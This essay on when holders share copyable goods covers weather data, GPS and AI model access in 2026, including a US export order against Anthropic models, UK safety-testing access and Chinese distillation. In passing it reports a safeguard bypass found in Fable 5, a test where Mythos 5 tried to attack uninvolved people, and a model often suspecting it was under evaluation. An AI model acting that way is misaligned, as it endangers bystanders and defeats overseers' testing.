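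Since 2025 ECMWF has run AI forecasting models alongside its older ones. The AI models produce global forecasts four times a day for up to 15 days ahead, and ECMWF releases open data from them as soon as each forecast is ready. Under the licence, anyone can copy, adapt or sell the forecasts if they credit the source. The same licence covers the model weights, so a weather service in Kenya could run the model itself.

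Delivery can still cost money. Much of the catalogue is free to download, but ECMWF may charge users who want the rest, or who want large amounts sent quickly. ECMWF's *Open Data Transition* reports that downloads from its portal rose from about 100 million files in June 2025 to about 200 million that November. The licence lets firms such as Amazon and Microsoft pass the data on from their own machines, which reduces the load on ECMWF.

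Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a harder test because taxpayers don't cover a company's costs. In August, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of a model that can give an extra day's warning of a tropical cyclone. DataNorth AI's *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* reports that other companies may use the code and weights commercially, which the licences for the laboratory's earlier weather models did not allow. A small version runs on a single chip in a free online notebook. In November, Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) added decades of rainfall data and satellite images from the datasets behind the laboratory's models.

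The timing suggests that Google gave up little by opening WeatherNext 2. Four weeks later, it launched a more advanced successor in its own products. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists these as Search, Gemini, Maps and its cloud service. ECMWF was also already giving away a competing model, so anyone Google refused could have used that instead.

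Google's forecast data come with more conditions than its released weights do. Anyone with a Google account can ask to join a list of approved users and doesn't need a paid contract. But Google applies separate, experimental terms to real-time data, which it defines as anything about the future or the past hour. Hirshleifer's distinction between private and public foreknowledge offers one explanation, since an energy trader will pay for a forecast of tomorrow's wind but not for old data. Another is that Google doesn't want people to rely on an experimental forecast when they decide whether to evacuate. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the terms alone which mattered more.

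### Whether free copying made the difference

In these cases, the holders lost little by sharing the part they gave away, and they gained from its wide use through receiver sales, better forecasts at home or a technical standard that others adopted. Users could often get something similar elsewhere. Where the good had a military use, the holder could withhold that part or block it in wartime.

These goods could be copied freely throughout, even when holders refused to share them. A GPS signal served any number of receivers in 1995, when the United States was degrading it, just as it did in 2001. Weather reports were equally easy to copy in 1938, 1943, 1975 and 1992. Between those dates, r, d or the holder's means of limiting them changed. The cost of a copy therefore can't explain why holders shared at some times and not at others.

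Some of this sharing happened even though it cost money. Weather services began exchanging observations in the age of the telegraph, when every message cost money to send. In 2000 the US Department of Transportation was spending at least $100 million a year on systems to make GPS more accurate for civilians, and the government planned to add two new civilian signals. The weather and GPS cases are both like the storm forecast in the decision-rule table.

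Free copying did affect how much holders gave away. If each GPS receiver had cost the United States $10 a year to serve, the 4 million receivers in use in 2000 would have cost $40 million, which the government could easily have added to a $500 million budget. But billions of phones now use satellite navigation, and serving 3 billion of them at that price would cost $30 billion a year. The government would probably have started to charge or ration long before then. Because an additional user costs nothing, the promise never became harder to keep as more people relied on it. COVAX's promise became harder to keep as more countries joined, because each one needed doses that others also wanted.

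This supports the optimist, but only on a weaker claim than premise 3. Once a holder has promised to share a good, free copying makes the holder much more likely to keep that promise when demand is high. It has less influence on whether the holder decides to share at all. These cases were also chosen because sharing took place, so they can't show how often holders of copyable goods decide to share.

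Many AI answers about medicine, farming or the weather would meet the same conditions. But a general AI advisor is harder to divide than GPS. The United States could put its civilian and military services on separate signals, while the same model weights can answer a question about malaria vaccines and one about breaking into a power grid. A company that hosts the model can try to block the second question. If it gives away the weights, it can't later cut off users in one region, as the United States can by jamming GPS signals there.

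## What AI companies and governments shared and withheld in 2026

In June 2026 the United States ordered an AI company to keep two models from foreigners. The company could not cut off only some users, as the United States can with GPS, so it switched the models off for Americans too. The government withdrew the order within weeks. In September it asked companies to keep newer models from British testers, but it reportedly dropped that request in October.

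These decisions test premise 3, that a holder who loses nothing by copying has no strong reason to withhold. Answering a question from London cost the same on 13 June as on 11 June, so the change in access between those dates must come from another part of the decision rule, either what the holder gains by sharing (b), the advantage it loses (r) or the harm it expects (d).

### Eighteen days in June

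Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked requests that might help someone break into computers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by then, more than the 120 that the White House had objected to in the spring.

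On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving two of its AI models to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

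Lutnick gave no reason, though he cited rules about foreign military intelligence. The administration was worried about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, seems to have prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

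Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed this. It said that the technique was narrow, that it had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same ones. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce what the report described. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but anyone with access to those models could have checked the claim.

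Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic ban. Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials expected any relaxation to apply to the whole world. Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) describes the source as close to President Trump. A minister told the House of Lords that week that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had used both models before their release to identify risks (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Britain had helped with the work and then lost access to the result, as it had in 1946. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also cut off people in allied countries who were using the models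 to defend computer systems.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI delayed the public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and gave it first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

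Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reported that only vetted American organisations regained Mythos 5 at first, and that Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to foreign partners.

### Whether an answer is an export

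The US Commerce Department can tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to exclude every foreigner in the world.

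Analysts worked out the order's legal basis from the letter after Bloomberg obtained a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on new technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

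It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Someone who queries a hosted model receives text but not the weights. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring such remote use under the export rules, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review adds that officials had treated the "release" of a technology as handing over something like source code, which Fable users never get. It says the government will probably reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of Fable's answers.

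Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory, in which a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make, for example, a cyberattack tool. Under that theory, the government could restrict the dangerous answers and still allow the answers about malaria. But the order restricted the models themselves, which blocked both kinds of answers.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending.

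Romer's point that excludability depends on law as well as technology applies here. Anthropic wanted to sell answers to foreigners, but the law, at least as the government read it, prevented that. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with chips. That seems wrong for a hosted model, because Anthropic controlled every route to it and shut them all within hours. The argument is much stronger for downloaded weights and saved answers. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus recalls that American attempts to restrict the export of encryption software in the 1990s largely failed.

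### The British institute's access

AISI is a useful case for distinguishing between motives for withholding, because it belongs to a close US ally, sells no AI models, and is tasked with finding dangers before the public does. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

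The institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, after the controls ended. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one of those tests, in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Anthropic and the American government both have reason to want such information, so the b of giving the institute access is well above zero.

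In September, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review advanced AI in future. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had no access to the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

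Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give their next models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official justified the request to Politico by saying that "they're American companies" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) and that the policy applied to every new advanced model. The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

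Giving American defenders a head start is a safety motive concerned only with harm to Americans. It would make sense if British testers were likely to leak a model or use it against American computers, but nobody seems to have suggested that they were. The companies had also launched the models on 22 September, so British customers could presumably use products that their government's experts had not tested in advance. The official's remark about American companies fits the advantage motive better. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thought Washington was coming to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. He called it "unserious" for Britain to plan on its testers' access for more than two years.

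The US government then reversed its request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and by December AISI had published results from testing it. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. So the institute was again getting Anthropic's strongest model before release, although the result does not show how long it had the model or whether American agencies went first. One model is not enough to refute McBride's prediction, which concerned the next two years.

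### Published proofs and withheld attacks

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, including slightly faster methods for multiplying very large numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

Two months later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

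OpenAI could have posted the attack as easily as the multiplication method, so c was about zero for both. They differ most clearly in d, because nobody can do much harm with a slightly faster way of multiplying, whereas a working attack on encryption could expose private messages and payments until their owners changed systems. Changing systems takes time even for experts. The two companies expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

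Anthropic's earlier decisions strengthen the safety explanation. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company announced a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it impractical.

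Anthropic described attacks that threatened no working system and withheld methods that might have threatened one. Its competitors were much the same in both cases, and copying was equally easy. Commercial advantage does not explain the difference well, because competitors could also learn from the July results that AI models are good at finding such weaknesses. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose what to announce and may have found other attacks that it never mentioned.

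The advantage motive is harder to rule out for the US government, because a state that can break an encryption method can read its rivals' messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which learned of the weaknesses from the companies, protects American systems and also spies on foreign ones. But on 2 December it publicly called for a faster move to the new standards. If the NSA had wanted above all to exploit the weaknesses, it would have had reason to keep quiet, since Moscow and Beijing could also act on the warning and change their encryption. It could still gain something from states that are slow to switch.

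The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the American government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the discovery, and that the agency confirmed the weaknesses were new and real. Sharing the discovery fits the safety motive, since Britain also has systems to protect. It also fits the advantage motive, because Britain is one of America's closest partners in spying and could share the benefit.

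Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. The companies also note in their statement that there are laboratories outside the United States. If safety is the main reason for withholding the methods, the companies should be willing to publish them once few important systems depend on the old cryptography, and continuing to withhold them after that would be harder to explain.

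OpenAI's mathematical results only partly support the optimist's argument. The company gave hundreds of valuable answers to everyone, including its competitors, which is more than the vaccine companies did with their recipes. But it kept the internal model that produced them. Publishing the proofs also advertised what OpenAI's models could do, shortly before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. Like Bostrom's software firm, OpenAI had something to gain by giving its work away, so we don't know what it would have done without that incentive.

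### Companies and their government

An AI company earns money when a foreign customer asks its model a question, but its government collects only a little of that money in tax. The government worries more about an attack on American hospitals or a stronger Chinese army. These interests conflicted sharply over the June order, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest product. The company said the product had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had strong financial reasons to keep it available, since investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

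Companies can still have their own safety motives. Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from general release in April, two months before the government restricted anything. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra model widely but at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

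Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were separated much like the civilian and military GPS signals, but less securely, because a single faulty filter could give Fable users some of Mythos 5's abilities. In June the company and the government disagreed about whether the filters were good enough.

We can apply the decision rule to the company and the government separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a British bank wants to use Fable 5. Anthropic expects 10 in fees, 1 in costs and 1 in damage to its reputation if someone misuses the model, so it would sell. The US government expects a benefit of 2 from tax and British goodwill, a loss of 1 in advantage, and harm of 4 to American systems if the safeguards fail. Its total loss of 5 exceeds the benefit, so it would refuse. If a better filter cut the expected harm to 0.5, the total loss would fall to 1.5 and the government would agree. Sharing requires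 both to agree, so the government can block a sale even when the company would gain a great deal from it.

In July the government began choosing which companies could use the newest models first, according to CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, and their lists had often included major business customers. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals for releases. In September the government was still making requests rather than giving orders, but companies that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight had good reason to comply.

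### Safety, advantage and bargaining

The timing of the June order supports the safety explanation. The government issued the order after the Amazon report and lifted it after Anthropic had trained a new filter that, the company says, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

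Banning Britons seems a strange way to keep a model from Chinese spies. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain. Rozenshtein added that barring foreign staff might exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. But if Sacks was right, officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, and export law was the tool they had to force the withdrawal. In that case, they may have expected a ban on foreigners to take the model offline for everyone. Exempting Britain would have defeated that purpose, which would explain why officials expected to relax the rule for all countries or for none.

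The safety explanation accounts less well for why the government targeted Fable 5. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things, and if so, removing Fable 5 prevented little harm. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, although it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

Some commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly welcomed the June order. A milder explanation is that officials used the order to press for commitments they could not otherwise compel. Ten days before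 the order, President Trump had set up a scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models, but it was voluntary.

The terms for ending the order support the milder version. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute. None of its published commitments concerns weapons or surveillance, so if the government imposed the order to win the Pentagon's argument with Anthropic, it gave up its leverage without getting what it wanted. Anthropic says some of the commitments reflected work it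 was already doing, so the government may have gained less from the order than the list suggests.

It is hard to tell whether the government was bargaining or acting out of concern for safety, because nearly everything it obtained would help it find dangerous abilities. An official who feared those abilities would have asked for much the same things. The refusal to Britain, at least, does not look like bargaining with Britain, since there is no report that Washington asked for anything in return for an exemption.

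An official statement supports the advantage explanation. A Commerce Department spokesman said that the government had "worked diligently to ensure America remains the global leader in AI", and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. But the order also took the models away from Americans and hurt one of the companies that American leadership depends on. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

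The order was also too short to help an American lead much. It lasted eighteen days, about 15 per cent of the four months by which Epoch AI estimated the best private models led the best downloadable ones. By contrast, the United States kept its atomic weapon designs from Britain for twelve years. A much shorter interruption can harm people who defend computer systems, so the ban may have hurt allied security teams more than any rival's AI programme.

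For four days at the end of June, more than 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5 and organisations abroad could not, which is the arrangement a state seeking advantage would want. The US government then withdrew the legal controls that kept the model in the country, and by July British government researchers were testing it.

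## What the holder of an AI advisor can credibly promise

When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, users abroad lost access within hours but kept the answers they had saved. A ministry that relies on an AI advisor therefore needs to know exactly what a sharing pledge covers.

A pledge is credible if the recipient has good reason to expect the holder to keep it. The holder may still want to keep it when the time comes, or may have made it impossible to break. Free copying makes an unbreakable pledge easier, because the holder can hand over a complete copy on the first day. COVAX's suppliers, by contrast, had to keep choosing to send doses month after month. But a holder can't reverse an unbreakable pledge that turns out to be a mistake, which may make it more reluctant to promise anything.

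### Weights, access, answers and money

A pledge could cover model weights, hosted access (use of a model on the holder's own machines), stored answers or a share of profits.

| What the pledge covers | Can the holder take it back? | Can the recipient check it? | Can it leak onward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, though it can withhold later versions | Partly, by running tests | Yes, the whole model |
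| Hosted access | Yes, within hours | Partly, by comparing answers with a paying customer's | Yes, answer by answer, and rivals can imitate the model |
| Stored answers | No | Easily for a formal proof, slowly for a vaccine design | Yes, each answer |
| A share of profits | Yes, before each payment | The payment, yes; whether it is the right share, only with audited accounts | No |

A country can be better off with hosted access that the holder can end than with a copy that nobody can take away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hosted access to the newest model is worth 10 a year to a country, and that the holder has a one in five chance each year of ending it for good. The access lasts five years on average, so it is worth 50. A copy of today's weights falls behind as newer models appear. If it is worth 10 in the first year and its value halves each year after that, it is worth 20 in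 total, before subtracting the cost of machines to run it.

The country should therefore prefer hosted access unless the harm from suddenly losing it would exceed 30, perhaps because hospitals had come to depend on it. Keeping an older set of weights in reserve would reduce that harm, so a pledge of both would be safer than hosted access alone.

Price matters too. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. They suggest that companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, but note that users elsewhere could pretend to be in a cheaper country.

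Free copying does not make a pledge of money easier to keep, because a company that gives money away no longer has it. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit now to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A company that promised 20 per cent of annual profits above $1 trillion would owe nothing today. If it ever earned $1.5 trillion in a year, it would owe $100 billion, and its shareholders would have a strong reason to look for a way out. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to keep such promises if the promises are legally binding from the start.

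Giving money reveals nothing about how to build an AI advisor, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology often helps more than money, partly because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. Hosted access can also come with conditions, so their point is stronger for stored answers and weights.

### Arrow's disclosure problem

A holder may want something in return for an answer, such as hospital data, minerals or support in a negotiation. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that trading information is difficult because a buyer doesn't know what it is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

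Suppose an AI advisor has worked out how to make a malaria vaccine that needs no refrigeration, and its holder offers the method to a health ministry in exchange for patient records. The ministry asks to see the method first. If the holder shows it, the ministry can copy it and keep the records. Otherwise, the ministry has to agree to the exchange without knowing whether the method works.

Arrow thought such a buyer might base its offer on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half the answers of this kind are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth nothing. A buyer that can't tell them apart will offer at most 50. A holder that could earn 60 by keeping a good answer to itself will refuse, although the buyer would have paid 80 if it had known the answer was good.

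Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that buyers can know what information would be useful before they receive it. A ministry can tell in advance that a vaccine needing no refrigeration would be useful, but it can't be sure that the seller was capable of finding the method and can be trusted to disclose it. A hosted AI advisor makes capability easier to judge, since the ministry can first test it on questions with known answers. Those tests are weaker evidence of how well it will answer a question nobody has answered before.

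For some mathematical claims, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that the claim is true without revealing anything else. But no such proof can show that a vaccine works in children, because that requires a trial.

Sellers often avoid the problem by selling a product instead of the information. *Contracting for technological information* notes that they commonly bundle technical information into a finished product, such as a computer chip or a drug, although the buyer may need only the information. A holder could likewise sell the heat-stable vaccine and keep the method secret. The buyer can then test what it is buying, but it gets doses, each of which can go to only one person, instead of a recipe it could copy for free.

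The holder could still give the advice away. Arrow thought that if information cost nothing to send, it would be best to give it to everyone. The problem he described arises when the holder wants to be paid, as a holder that loses some advantage by sharing probably will.

### How easy copying can lead to refusal

Arrow also pointed out that any one buyer can destroy a seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Even if a buyer means to keep the secret, part of it may get out when the buyer uses it or when employees change jobs. Pakistan's copies of Dutch centrifuge designs later reached Iran and Libya. A holder therefore has to consider who might eventually get an answer as well as who is asking for it.

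A small risk of a leak can outweigh what a holder gains by sharing with an ally, as it did for the security agency that withheld a software flaw. The holder might have agreed to provide a machine that the ally couldn't copy or resell.

A holder that would refuse to share an answer with one friendly state may still gain by sharing it with many, because it can lose its secret only once. Suppose that the holder gains 5 for each friendly state that gets the answer, that each state has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it to a rival, and that the holder loses 600 if any of them does. With one friend, it gains 5 and expects to lose 6, so it refuses. With n friends, the chance that at least one leaks the answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten friends and 85 per cent for 190. With ten friends, the holder gains 50 and expects to lose 57, so it still refuses. With 190, it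 gains 950 and expects to lose about 510, so it should share with all of them. It breaks even at about 40 friends.

A holder in this position would rather share an answer with nobody or nearly everybody than with a few. This favours broad pledges to share answers that would do only moderate damage in a rival's hands. But if a leak would cause a loss of 6,000, as a leaked method of attacking power grids might, the holder should refuse to share the answer, no matter how many of the 190 states are friends.

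### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights on a private server doesn't fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends the model many questions and trains its own weaker model on the replies. The weaker model picks up some of the same abilities, even though the developer never sees the weights.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say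 the companies got around location bans through resellers known as transfer stations and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. They say some also tried to extract the step-by-step reasoning behind the models' replies.

American companies had made similar complaints. In February, Anthropic said that three of the six had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like a busy programmer's normal use. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

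China rejected the September accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. It also threatened countermeasures against any action.

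The American agencies also call distillation generally legitimate, so the two governments mainly disagree about when it becomes improper. In its statement, as Xinhua reported it, the ministry did not address the resellers or the false accounts. Its comparison with American companies is also weak when a Chinese developer has released its model for others to build on, because distilling that model breaks no rule. But the American companies that complained would benefit commercially from restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

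It is harder to say how much the leaders lose. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation can shorten an American lead but can't reverse it. But a company could combine distillation with good research of its own.

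Distillation makes it harder for a company to promise hosted access to everyone, since a university in Nairobi and a front for a competitor may look much the same to the company. The company can limit how much each user asks, hide the model's reasoning or block whole countries, but each measure also affects honest users. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that restrictions meant to prevent imitation could rule out uses with large social benefits.

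### Whether open models make withholding pointless

The optimist can fairly reply that an American company gains nothing by refusing to answer a question if a Chinese company gives away a model that can answer it. The recipient gets the answer anyway, so the danger is the same, and the American company loses a customer. In the decision rule, r and d should include only the loss and harm that refusal would prevent, and a good enough substitute brings both close to zero.

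Markets may then achieve much of what a pledge is meant to achieve. Dennis and colleagues list five challenges to benefit-sharing schemes, the first of which is that markets may make them redundant. They note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2.

The strength of the reply depends on how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI's June estimate of about four months suggests that withholding an answer usually only delays others from getting it. Suppose that exclusive use of an answer is worth 10 a month to its holder, and that sharing it would bring 25 in goodwill. With a four-month gap, the holder keeps the answer because exclusive use is worth 40. If the gap shrinks to two months, exclusive use is worth only 20, so the holder shares. A four-month delay matters little to a malaria programme that will run for a decade, but it matters a lot to someone who has found a flaw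 in a rival's computers.

American companies' choices suggest that the gap matters little for much everyday work. ABC News reported in September that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was gaining popularity in the United States, where some people see Chinese models as cheaper and more efficient. Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have both used Chinese open models, although they could have bought American ones. Cursor is the stronger example because programming is demanding. But these choices don't show that Chinese models can match the best ones at designing drugs or breaking into networks.

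In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities even though capable open models were available, which suggests they still saw a point in withholding. Open models seem to have weakened the case for withholding ordinary answers much more than the case for withholding the most dangerous or valuable ones.

The supply of open models may also not last. Chinese developers release them for reasons such as winning users, and could stop once those reasons no longer apply. Dennis and colleagues add that rising development costs could reduce the competition that has kept developers releasing good open models. And if Chinese models owe much of their progress to distillation, the optimist's substitute partly depends on leaks that American companies are trying to stop. If those companies succeed, the gap would widen and withholding would become worthwhile again.

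### What the main proposals assume about motive

Dennis and colleagues sort proposals by whether they share resources (such as chips, data and training), access to AI systems, or financial proceeds. They find three motives for sharing: promoting growth in poorer countries, helping those countries control their own technology, and advancing the sharer's foreign policy. The last motive is probably the most dependable, because it doesn't require a holder to act against its own interests. The United States may subsidise its models in Africa to keep customers from choosing Chinese ones, much as it once promoted its reactors. A recipient can rely on this kind of sharing as long as the rivalry lasts.

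It also gives the holder power over the recipient. Dennis and colleagues describe how a state could create new export controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. It could also wait until another country's public services depended on its models and then threaten to cut off access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think current plans are more likely to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China than to reduce it. They point to poorer countries that supplied genetic material for research but usually didn't get the resulting products in return.

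Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies modelled partly on Gavi, which would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. The proposal assumes that the main obstacles are price and suitability, so a company will share its product if someone pays for it and helps adapt it. That assumption is reasonable for a crop adviser that works in Amharic, but less so for the newest general model, which a company may refuse to sell at any price the Collaborative could afford.

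The Collaborative's other, more ambitious proposed purpose is to give countries access to its models in return for accepting safety rules or limits on military AI. Its promises would be more credible to members because many governments would own it, so no single one could easily switch it off. But more members would also mean more chances of a leak. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that widely used models may be hard to protect from imitation, and suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Its members would then have to agree on which states to exclude.

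*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies protect their own security by regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with states that join them, and denying advanced chips to those that stay out. The benefits would compensate members for accepting the rules. A holder that fears dangerous AI elsewhere therefore has a selfish reason to share, since it gets safer behaviour in return.

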